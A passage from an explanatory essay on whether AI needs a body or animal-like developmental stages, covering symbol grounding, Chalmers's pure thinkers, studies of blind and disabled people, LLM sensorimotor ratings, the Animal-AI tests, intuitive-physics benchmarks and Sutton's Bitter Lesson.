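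This was a good objection to hand-written rules, but it does not show that a body is necessary, because a neural network also responds to a situation without consulting stated rules. Dreyfus recognised this and gave a different argument in the 1992 edition of his book. A network can generalise from its examples in many ways, and he thought it would generalise as people do only if it had needs and a body like ours. LLMs count against this prediction, at least for language, since they usually interpret new sentences much as people would.

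Human writing may have supplied what Dreyfus expected from the body, because it reflects what matters to people. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) suggests that training on text gives LLMs much of the background that embodied skills require. As evidence, he cites work in which brief further training adapted a text-trained model's internal representations to controlling a body. The model still needed that training, so Dreyfus may be right about skills such as riding a bicycle.

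### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known argument for the meaning claim. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese symbols. A person who already spoke another language might manage this with great difficulty, as scholars who decipher ancient scripts do, because they know a language and the world it describes. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone who knew no language, and he compares a program that only manipulates symbols to this person.

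Harnad's solution is to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A neural network would learn from images which features distinguish horses from similar animals, and the word "horse" would name that category. It would learn "stripes" in the same way. The system could then define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. He says that "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler words.

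*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how many words must be grounded directly before definitions can supply the meanings of the rest. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, including Harnad, put the minimum at about 1% of a dictionary, or 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000. Nobody learns a language this way, but the result suggests that even if Harnad is right, a machine might need rather little contact with the world.

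LLMs make the argument harder to apply. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, and he saw neural networks as part of the answer. But the networks he had in mind would learn from images, while a text-only LLM learns from words, so his question about where meaning comes from still arises. We now know more about how much a learner can get from words. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues translated individual words between languages without a bilingual dictionary or any translated text, by matching patterns in how words occur together. Their program only linked symbols to other symbols, but it did something close to deciphering a language without any experience of the world.

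Even a camera might not satisfy everyone who accepts the meaning claim. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle replied to the suggestion of adding cameras and microphones by saying they would supply "just more Chinese". If he is right, giving a computer a body would not give its symbols meaning. Harnad, by contrast, thinks the right causal connection to objects is enough. That connection need not involve legs or hands, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts the need for grounding but denies the need for a body.

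### Whether every intelligent agent has a body

Fellous and colleagues hypothesize that general intelligence requires embodiment, partly on the premise that all the agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But natural selection acts on organisms, which all have bodies, so evolved intelligence would always come with a body, whether or not it needed one. The premise should therefore not change how likely we think the hypothesis is.

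The word "agreed" also weakens the premise. Chen and colleagues think LLMs already have human-level intelligence, but many other researchers disagree. As long as they disagree, the premise excludes the only candidates that could count against the hypothesis. Fellous and colleagues also suggest describing intelligence more broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. An LLM does not reproduce, so it would not count as intelligent under that description, however well it thinks.

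They also point to the continuity between the complex behaviour of animals such as chimpanzees and that of people. This continuity is good evidence about how human intelligence arose, but not about whether it could arise another way. Better evidence on that question has to come from cases where bodies and experience vary, such as animals reared in unusual conditions, people with disabilities from birth, and machines.

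### Kittens that could not walk

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel. *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes how one kitten of each pair walked, pulling the other along in a carrier, so both saw much the same things. The researchers tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but the carried kittens did not seem to distinguish the two sides. According to *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, the carried kittens also had trouble placing their paws by sight. Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself to develop normal visual skills.

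The passengers may have seen depth normally. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the objection that they may only have lacked practice in connecting what they saw to their own movements, since every test required them to move. They performed normally after only two days of running about in the light. Attention may have mattered too, since a kitten that rides past the same walls for hours has little reason to look at them. Richard Walk and colleagues (1988) reported that kittens that could not walk also learned to judge depth when they were given something interesting to watch. The carousel therefore gives reasonable evidence that movement helps a young animal guide its body by sight, but little evidence about how concepts form.

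### People who have never seen or walked

Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar reasons. The blind participants seem to have learned how colour works from language better than they learned the colours of particular things. This is nearly the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke thought, which was that a person born blind could learn facts about colours but not understand them. The study is good evidence that someone can acquire much of a sensory concept without the sense, although these people could hear, touch and move, and may have built on concepts from those abilities.

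Evidence about movement is harder to interpret, because many conditions that severely limit movement from birth, such as cerebral palsy, can also damage parts of the brain needed for thinking. Spinal muscular atrophy is a better test because it weakens muscles by killing the nerve cells that control them, but largely spares the parts of the brain involved in thinking. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and teenagers with this disease, many of whom had never walked. Their average intelligence scores were no lower than those of their siblings or other healthy children. Walking and exploring are therefore not necessary for normal human intelligence, though these children could see, hear and feel, and most could use their hands to some extent.

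People can also understand movements they cannot make. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) studied five people born with no arms or very short ones, who recognised and predicted other people's hand movements about as well as anyone else. This counts against the strong view that people can understand an action only by mentally rehearsing it with their own body.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a more extreme case in 1985. Madeleine was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, but she was intelligent and well read, because other people had read to her all her life. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited her case against Dreyfus, who replied that she still had feelings and a body with a front and a back. The sociologist Harry Collins concluded from the case that an individual needs very little body to learn a language from people who have bodies, although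 a community without bodies might never have developed that language. His distinction fits LLMs well, since they learn from a community of people with bodies. It leaves open whether an individual could do without even the little that Madeleine had.

### What LLMs know about sensing and moving

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 features. They used existing ratings of the same words from more than 4,000 people. Seven features, such as pleasantness and concreteness, had no direct link to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body.

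People also differ from one another, so Xu and colleagues compared how closely a model agreed with a person to how closely two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less with a person than another person did.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensorimotor features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
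| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 2023 preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* reports how closely GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's rankings of words correlated with people's average rankings, where 1 means the order was identical. Both models exceeded 0.9 for how pleasant things are. For how much people experience things through their feet and legs, GPT-3.5 reached 0.38 and GPT-4 reached 0.58. For vision, GPT-3.5 reached 0.27 and GPT-4 reached 0.76.

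Training on images may explain part of this improvement. GPT-4 improved most on the features that human ratings link most closely to vision, and this link accounts for about 70% of the variation in its gains. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, the figure is only 26%. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI did not publish the details. GPT-4's taste ratings matched individual people's as closely as those people's ratings matched each other. It is unlikely to have learned this from images, because human ratings of taste and vision are almost unrelated. Gemini, which was also trained on images, did not match people's ratings on any of the senses.

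Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement because people seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or because understanding movement depends on having a body. Only the second explanation supports the acquisition claim, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The experiment also tested only indirectly whether the models had sensory concepts. When asked how much they experienced things, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience them. A high score therefore shows knowledge of what human experience is like, which a paralysed person could also have, and a low score does not show that the model would fail at any other task.

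Those models were mostly from 2023, but a newer study also finds a gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, emotions and inner states, social content, and associations with other words. For example, someone might connect "justice" with a courtroom, a feeling of anger or the word "law". The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models did no better.

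The results were very different when the researchers named the features and asked for ratings. On 751 nouns and 14 features, the best model reached 0.76, not far below the human figure of about 0.89, and here larger models did better. The models therefore seem to have learned much of what people associate with these words, but do not mention it unprompted as people do. Translation is unlikely to be the main cause of this gap. The human participants saw the 293 nouns in German and the models saw them in English, but a second experiment with other words found a similar gap. The main cause may be that models tend to answer like a reference book, since developers train them to give informative answers. Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside some models that tracked sensory and social content, and strengthening these patterns made the models mention more of it.

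Other results suggest that text contains more sensory information than models usually show. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that asking a text-only model to imagine seeing or hearing something makes its internal representations more like those of models trained on images or sound. It also cites evidence that LLMs arrange colour words in a way that resembles how people perceive colours. Qiu (2025) concludes that concepts with a human-like structure can emerge from predicting language alone. That fits the findings about blind people, but a model with this structure can still have the large gaps on movement, since it may group things as people do while having much less information about how people handle them.

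### Chalmers's pure thinkers

Chalmers argues that thought without senses is possible in principle. He asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in this description seems contradictory. He holds that what we can coherently conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, so anyone who says a pure thinker is impossible has to give such a reason.

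He considers several proposals, including that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience and that all thought involves the body or the environment. He says the evidence for each supports only a weaker claim about some thoughts. The concept *red* may involve the experience of seeing red, but it is much less plausible that the concept *two* involves any particular experience. He also allows that science might discover a hidden feature of thinking that depends on the senses, as chemistry discovered that water contains hydrogen, but he sees no good candidate yet.

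Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *walking*, and that it could know space only as a mathematical structure. If it could also exchange text, it would gain many more concepts. By reading about Barack Obama, it could think about Obama himself, because a causal chain through other people links the name to him. Most of us can think about Aristotle only in this way.

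The best reply is that a pure thinker is possible, but we still have to explain how it got its concepts. Chalmers himself thinks that a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. LLMs do learn, but from people who had senses. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an LLM exploits this human grounding in experience "without possessing it". On this view, someone who has never seen an elephant can borrow the word from others because they already understand "animal" and "large" from experience, but a system that had to borrow every word would not already understand any of the words needed to explain a new one.

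Chalmers could answer that logic and arithmetic give a machine trained on text something to build on. This seems right for abstract thought but less so for space. Text can teach the machine that most people write with their right hand and that the heart is usually a little to the left. But someone could swap the words "left" and "right" throughout the text without disturbing any of the relations between them and other words, so the machine cannot learn from text alone which side is which. It would need to know this to pick up a cup on the left, but almost never to answer written questions.

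Experiments cannot settle the meaning claim, because they measure what a person or machine does, and Searle would deny that a computer understood Chinese even if its answers were perfect. They do provide some evidence about the use claim. Damage to the brain's motor areas can make it harder to process words for actions, which suggests that people normally use those areas to think about action. But people born without arms understand hand movements, and people who lose most of their movement can continue to reason, so the use claim is false for many concepts.

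Experiments bear most directly on the acquisition claim. Blind people and text-only models can acquire a great deal without the relevant sense, which makes the claim implausible for concepts in general. It could still be true for concepts of movement, where the models have done worst. To test this, researchers would have to give two otherwise identical models the same information about movement, one in words and the other through a body. Chalmers predicts that the two models would do equally well on written tasks if they were powerful enough. He notes that the versions of GPT-4 with and without image training got similar scores on standard exams, but those exams contained little that a reader would need a body to learn.

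## AI systems tested on animal cognition tasks

Asking an LLM for words or ratings shows what it can say about objects and movement, but not whether it can use that knowledge to complete a task. Animals cannot answer questions, so researchers test them by putting food where an animal can reach it only by using a particular ability, such as remembering where the food went. Since about 2019, researchers have given AI systems the same tasks. This is the most direct way to find out whether a machine has the abilities that the stepwise route would build first.

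### Why use tests made for animals

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) compares animal experiments with the games that AI researchers often use as tests. Chess and Go were not designed to measure one ability, so a high score does not show which ability produced it. Developers can also train a program on millions of rounds of the game they will test it on, whereas animal researchers often count only an animal's first encounter with an apparatus. Careful experimenters also remove cues that would give the answer away, such as a scent trail in a maze. They test the same ability with several set-ups, in case the animal has only learned a sequence of movements that works in one of them.

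Machines are easier to test than animals in some ways, because researchers can reset them and repeat a test thousands of times, and fear of the laboratory doesn't affect the results. But a rat can already see and walk when the experiment begins, and it wants food. An artificial agent that starts with random weights has to learn all of this before the test can measure anything else, so its failures are even harder to interpret than an animal's.

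### One task from set-up to score

Crosby and colleagues built a virtual arena, Animal-AI, in a video game engine. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describe the current version in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025). The arena is 40 units square and the agent is one unit across. At each step the agent receives an image of what is in front of it and can move forwards or backwards, turn by 6 degrees, or move and turn at once.

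One detour task recreates the transparent-cylinder test that MacLean and colleagues gave to many species. The agent starts beside the closed wall and has to turn away from the food it can see, go round to an open end and enter.

The score is the value of the food collected, minus the share of the time limit used up:

R = v − n/t

Here v is the food's value, n the number of steps taken and t the step limit. Suppose the food is worth 1 and the limit is 250 steps. An agent that reaches the food after 100 steps scores 1 − 100/250 = 0.6, and one that never reaches it scores −1. With a pass mark of 0, the agent passes if it reaches the food within the limit. Every task comes in three versions, with changes such as a different starting position, so an agent that passes one by luck will probably fail another.

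Tasks with hidden food use the same scoring. For example, the food may roll out of sight where there are two barriers, only one of them large enough to hide it. An agent that keeps track of the food should search behind the larger barrier.

### The 2019 competition

About 60 teams spent four months preparing agents for the first Animal-AI competition. They had the arena and all its objects and could build their own practice tasks, but they did not see the 300 test tasks. GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020) lists the ten categories that entrants were told about, from finding food to causal reasoning, and names the top three agents as Trrrrr, Ironbar and Sirius. Most entrants used reinforcement learning.

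Crosby and colleagues sorted the 900 versions of the tasks into twelve finer categories. For comparison, they tested a simple hand-written rule that adds up the coloured pixels on each side of the image, then turns towards food and away from harmful objects. The averages below cover only the entrants that beat this rule overall. The best scores in different categories came from different agents.

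| Tests passed | Simple rule | Entrants' average | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic food-finding | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Detours | 0.0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Mazes with many arms | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Working out where food must be | 0.0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Waiting for better food | 32.1% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Falling or supported food | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
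| Food that goes out of sight | 0.0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Choosing the larger amount | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Familiar tasks, new colours or situations | 26.7% | 35.0% | 54.4% |
| Familiar tasks, lights going out | 28.9% | 40.5% | 57.8% |

An agent that matched the top entrant in each category would still have failed about half of the 900 tests. The entrants did worst at using tools, where the best agent passed 12 of 126 tests.

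Two of the results are poor measures of the abilities they were meant to test. The simple rule cannot count, but it did as well as the average entrant at choosing the larger amount, probably because more food fills more pixels. Researchers who test animals' sense of number vary the size of the items for this reason. The entrants did worse than the rule when the food was falling or supported. Crosby and colleagues observed that many agents failed to recognise food in the top half of the image, apparently because they had practised mainly with food on the ground. These agents might have failed the tests even if they had understood gravity.

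The winning agent succeeded partly because its developer, Denys Makoviichuk, gave it a small reward for moving upwards. This made it seek out ramps, which some of the hidden tasks happened to require. The reward gave the agent the kind of head start that animals inherit.

### Agents and children

A task that animals solve in a laboratory may be much harder in a video game, so the competition could not show whether its tasks were reasonable. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, therefore compares 30 of the competition's agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The children played 40 of the tasks at home, four from each of the ten categories, after a two-minute video and some practice rounds.

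On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing between good and bad objects, but the children did significantly better in the other eight categories. The average agent did not pass the tasks with obstacles, changed surroundings, hidden food, quantities or tools. The children also found the tool tasks hard, though each of the 40 tasks was solved by at least six children. The agents Trrrrr and Ironbar did better than only about 22% of the children.

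The agents' errors are more informative than their average scores. In two of the tasks, a Y-shaped fence separated the agent from the food. The food was inside the Y and the agent outside in the first task, and their positions were reversed in the second. Trrrrr passed the first and did very badly on the second. An agent that understood how to get round a fence would have passed both, so Trrrrr had probably learned something narrower. The agents as a group also did worse at walking up to food when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours.

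The comparison was not quite equal. Children had twice as much time and could learn from one task to the next. The agents received exact data on their own speed, which may explain why the best two beat the average child when the lights went out. The researchers excluded agents that did badly on the easiest tasks. The analysis also included fewer than half of the 107 children who started, and those who gave up may have been the ones who found the game hardest.

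Ten-year-olds did not clearly outscore six-year-olds, but children who often played video games with a joystick tended to fall into a different group from those who did not. The scores therefore partly reflect skill with the controls, which weakens them as a measure of children's understanding. However, skill with the controls can hardly explain why an AI agent gets around a fence only from one side.

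### A newer learner and a test of stages

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later tried Dreamer-v3, a program that learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on its own predictions. Unlike the competitors, it trained on one version of each of the 300 tasks before the researchers tested it on all three versions, but it would still have come 25th in a field of 64.

The table gives each agent's estimated odds of passing compared with an agent that acts at random. The odds are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing.

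| Agent | Odds compared with random actions | Place among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6 to 10 | 47 | – |
| Trrrrr | 22 | 1 |
| Ironbar | 22 | 2 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 6.5 | 25 |
| Hand-written rule | 6.2 | 27 |
| Random actions | 1 | 60 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.6 | 61 |

If random actions passed 5% of a set of tests, these odds would imply pass rates of about 71% for children, 54% for the two winners and 25% for Dreamer-v3. Voudouris and colleagues think more practice or a better sequence of tasks would have helped Dreamer-v3. The amount of practice cannot fully explain its lower score, because Ironbar, one of the winners, trained for 20 million steps and Dreamer-v3 for 25 million. Both winners used customised versions of PPO, whose standard version came 61st, so their developers' choices seem to have mattered more than the basic method.

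A second experiment in the same work bears more directly on the stepwise route. An agent had to press a button to release food, as a rat presses a lever. One copy of Dreamer-v3 practised only the full task. Another practised in five stages, starting right in front of the button and then progressively further away. Each copy practised for two million steps in total, and the one that learned in stages did better. PPO performed no better than chance with either kind of training.

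The comparison is fair because the staged agent received no extra practice. But the researchers designed the stages as easier versions of the final task. The result therefore supports teaching simple things first, but it does not show that worm-like abilities are a good preparation for mouse-like ones, because animal abilities did not evolve as planned steps toward later ones.

### Language models in the arena

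All of these agents learned by acting in the arena. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three LLMs that could take in images (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) without training them in the arena. At each step, a model saw one image and wrote a short script with three commands: one to move, one to turn and one to reason about the situation in words. The instructions explained what the objects did and warned about transparent walls.

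The models attempted the same 40 tasks as the children, three times each. They completed some tasks in the two easiest categories and a few in others. They did no better than the ten best agents from 2019 in any category, and the children outperformed the models in all ten categories. Showing the models a worked example, to match the children's video, made no consistent difference in the three categories where the researchers tried it.

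Some of these failures were probably due to the controls. The model saw nothing while a script ran, so if it turned all the way round to look for food, it could miss food that it passed halfway through the turn. The program also rounded turns down to a multiple of 6 degrees, so a model that correctly worked out a 5-degree turn did not turn at all. If the food was 20 units away, the model would pass about 1.7 units to one side of it. A child would correct the error while approaching. The researchers also limited each attempt to 30 scripts to save money, and gave the models no memory of earlier tasks.

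The low scores in the harder categories are also imprecise. Each model had only 12 attempts per category, and a model that failed all 12 could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%. The uncertainty is even larger than this suggests, because the calculation assumes independent attempts, and a model's three attempts at the same task are not independent.

These results are also dated, since all three models come from the first half of 2024 and developers have replaced them several times since. None of the Animal-AI studies described here includes a later LLM. The results still show that a system in 2024 could answer difficult written questions but have trouble reaching food. That counts somewhat against the strong version of the stepwise claim, but not against the middle version, which allows the competences to come in any order.

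### Intuitive physics

Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding of how objects behave, such as knowing that a toy still exists when it is behind a screen. Video tests of this understanding don't require the AI system to steer, only to watch. Psychologists test babies in a similar way, and babies often look longer at an impossible event than at a possible one.

Early results for LLMs were poor. Mecattaf and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which models that could process video did no better than chance at identifying whether a scene was physically plausible. In another test, which used pictures of stacked blocks, only GPT-4V did better than chance at identifying whether the stack was stable.

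Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025), at Meta, studied the expectations of V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They measured these expectations directly, because a model might have the right ones and still be bad at answering questions about them. They counted a response as correct if the network's prediction errors were larger for an impossible event than for a matching possible one. V-JEPA was correct about 98% of the time on one standard test, where guessing would give 50%, and a version trained on only a week of video scored above chance. LLMs that took in video and answered in words scored much closer to chance.

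V-JEPA learned some basic facts about objects by watching alone, without ever moving anything, which is evidence against the acquisition claim for such concepts. But success on simple scenes did not carry over well to complicated ones. Later in 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues reported that most systems scored near chance on a harder test, IntPhys 2, on which people made almost no mistakes.

*DeepPHY* (2025) tested whether models that take in both images and text could use physical knowledge in tasks where they had to act and then deal with the consequences. Even the best models struggled to plan several precise steps in a changing scene, although they could describe the physics involved.

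*InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tests models on scenes that obey the laws of physics and scenes that break them. A model sees a few examples, then predicts what will happen in a new scene. It could predict ordinary scenes by recalling what it learned in training, but when the laws are different it has to work out the new rule from the examples. The models struggled to do this. The altered scenes are a good control for memorisation, but a model that fails on them may still have a sense of ordinary physics, just as a mouse that copes well with real gravity might be confused if gravity changed direction.

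In *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA reports that further training on selected physical data, followed by reinforcement learning, significantly improved its models' scores on tests of physical understanding. NVIDIA designed both the training and the tests around its own list of physical abilities, so some of the gain may not extend to other tests. If the improvement is real, these models acquired some of their physical sense after they learned language.

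### How the tests can mislead

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that researchers who study animals have dealt for decades with the problems that AI researchers now face, and that AI researchers could avoid many mistakes by adopting their methods. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposes six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a talk she gave in 2025:

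1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and use controls to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish what a system can do from what a particular test allows it to show.
6. Study its errors, and publish negative results.

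A position paper by Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2025) also draws principles from animal research, and Rane's group has used transitive inference as a test case: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In the usual animal version, the experimenter rewards choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offers a choice between B and D. Each of these was right in one training pair and wrong in another. A choice between A and E would prove little, because the animal has always been rewarded for A and never for E. A similar control for an LLM would shuffle the statements so that the model could not succeed by picking whichever item came first.

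If a system's training data included the test questions or similar ones, it may recall the answers and look more capable than it is. This problem is called contamination. The Animal-AI tasks were hidden in 2019 but have been public since 2020, and developers train LLMs on much of what is public. Researchers can avoid the problem by generating new versions of the tasks, which is easy to do in the Animal-AI arena.

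Shortcuts also inflate scores. Mitchell's group tested AI models on small puzzles that involve finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. At those rates, a model that solved 80 out of 100 puzzles would have found the intended rule in only 56, while a person who solved 70 would have found it in 63. The models' other rules were often about details such as the numbers that stood for the colours. Mitchell found that the models' stated rules nearly always matched the grids they produced, which suggests that the models had really used those rules.

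Interface limits can instead cause a score to hide an ability. The same models did badly when they received the puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, and in some cases they stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. The psychologist Jean Piaget may have underestimated babies for a similar reason. Because babies younger than about nine months do not search for hidden objects, he concluded that they do not know the objects still exist, but they may have been unable to coordinate the search.

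Human-centred assumptions can bias a comparison for or against AI. An exam that tests people's medical skill well may overrate an LLM that has memorised far more than any student. But researchers also tend to overrate people. Bending a wire into a hook, which a crow famously did, seems simple to adults, but *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* reports that children do not reliably think of it until they are 8 to 10. If the researchers had assumed that every child would pass the tool-use tasks, they would have held the AI agents to a standard that most children miss.

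A serious practical objection to such careful testing is that it can take too long. Mitchell describes a 2007 study which found that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 another group suggested that the babies just liked seeing the climber bounce at the top. The first group disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. That took 17 years, whereas an AI model is usually out of date within one or two. Mitchell says that people have dismissed her own negative results because AI is improving so fast.

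AI systems improve quickly, so a failure by an older model may not be permanent. Researchers still need controls, and a good one remains useful after newer models replace the one whose weakness it first revealed. For example, once someone has built a task in which the agent and the food swap places around a fence, testing the next model on it takes very little time.

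## The case for going straight to human or superhuman level

People who favour the direct route think that a machine can skip the animal stages by learning from what people have written. Their argument has four steps:

1. Evolution had to build every human ability from simpler ones, and every animal along the way had to survive and breed.
2. Human writing records much of what the finished minds produced, including proofs, plans, jokes and arguments.
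3. A learner cannot predict this writing well without acquiring some of the abilities that went into it.
4. Such a learner can therefore gain those abilities without repeating the history behind them.

The first step is true, and it suggests that the order of the stages may have had little to do with thinking. An animal that could reason but not find food would have starved, so finding food had to come first whether or not reasoning depends on it. A computer in a data centre doesn't need to find food. But the writing exists only because animals went through those stages. At most, the direct route shows that a machine doesn't have to repeat the stages once people have gone through them.

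The second step is only partly true. People publish proofs but seldom their failed attempts, and they rarely write down common knowledge or skills they cannot put into words. The direct route should therefore produce machines better at algebra than at crossing a room.

### What predicting text requires

The third step depends on how the training procedure scores a prediction. A model that gives the actual next word a probability p receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits. Suppose a text contains "347 × 286 = 99,242". A model that guesses each of the five digits at random receives a penalty of 5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 16.6 bits, while one that can multiply receives almost none. A model could also memorise the answers, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so learning to multiply takes far less storage. Training may still favour learning it only weakly,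 because if such a multiplication comes up once in a million words, knowing how to do it lowers the average penalty by less than 0.00002 bits per word.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model trained to predict text learns about the things the text describes. They trained a small network on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to choose legal moves almost every time. The researchers could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network mostly chose moves that were legal in the new position. It had therefore built a model of the board and was using it to choose moves. This is weaker evidence about subjects that people describe vaguely or rarely, because Othello has a few exact rules and the network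 was trained on millions of complete games.

The conclusion follows if it is limited to "some" abilities. Extending it to human-level intelligence requires the further assumption that whatever is missing from text is either unnecessary or available from another source.

### Aircraft and birds

Defenders of the direct route often point out that aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, and the history of flight fits their argument quite well. The Wright brothers got an idea for controlling roll from watching birds twist their wings, but they chose their wing shapes by testing about 200 of them in a wind tunnel. Nobody had to build a mechanical bird first. Building a machine that flies like a bird turned out to be harder than building an aeroplane. The German company Festo presented SmartBird, a robot gull that takes off and flies by flapping its wings, in 2011, more than a century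 after the first powered aeroplane flight.

The comparison between birds and aircraft shows that engineers can sometimes achieve what an animal does by other means, but not that they can do so for thought. The same equations of lift apply to a gull's wing and an airliner's, and engineers could measure the lift directly. There is no comparable theory of intelligence, so nobody can calculate which features of an animal mind are essential, like the wing's shape, and which are dispensable, like the feathers.

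### The Bitter Lesson

The most influential defence of building in as little as possible is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that building in human knowledge about a problem helps at first, but simpler, more general methods eventually do better because they can use more computing as it gets cheaper.

Sutton's main example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he wants researchers to build in only the means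 of discovering things.

Many researchers read the essay as support for scaling up LLMs. An LLM starts with almost no hand-written knowledge of grammar or facts, and it improves predictably with size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's average prediction penalty fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing used in training, so ten times the computing lowered the penalty by about 11%. Karpathy (2025) writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at the leading laboratories routinely judge an idea by whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits from extra computing without further work.

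Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people had designed the convolutional networks that succeeded at vision, including their built-in assumptions about images. Much of the human ingenuity had moved from writing rules to designing the network and its data. The correction is fair, but most of Sutton's pattern still holds, because one such assumption replaced thousands of hand-written rules.

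The essay counts against a stepwise programme in which engineers design separate modules for space, objects and other animals by hand, because Sutton lists space and objects among the things researchers should stop trying to build in. The essay doesn't count against building a machine that learns animal skills for itself.

### Sutton on squirrels

Sutton does not think his essay supports LLMs as the way to human-level AI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that they use massive computing, but said that they also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another example of the mistake his essay describes.

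Sutton argued that LLMs mimic people instead of learning how the world works, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. This distinction is not so sharp, because people write about what happened. An LLM that predicts the results in a chemistry paper has to predict something about how chemicals behave, as well as how chemists write. The Othello network also shows that learning from a record of moves can produce a model of the game. Sutton is right, though, that an LLM learns such a model from other people's accounts, and that in use it does not normally test the model and correct its weights.

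He also told Patel that LLMs have no goal, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong. That describes pretraining reasonably well, since the model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next. It fits later training badly, because developers also reward models for solving problems. When Patel raised this, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a mathematician can calculate the consequences of an assumption but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

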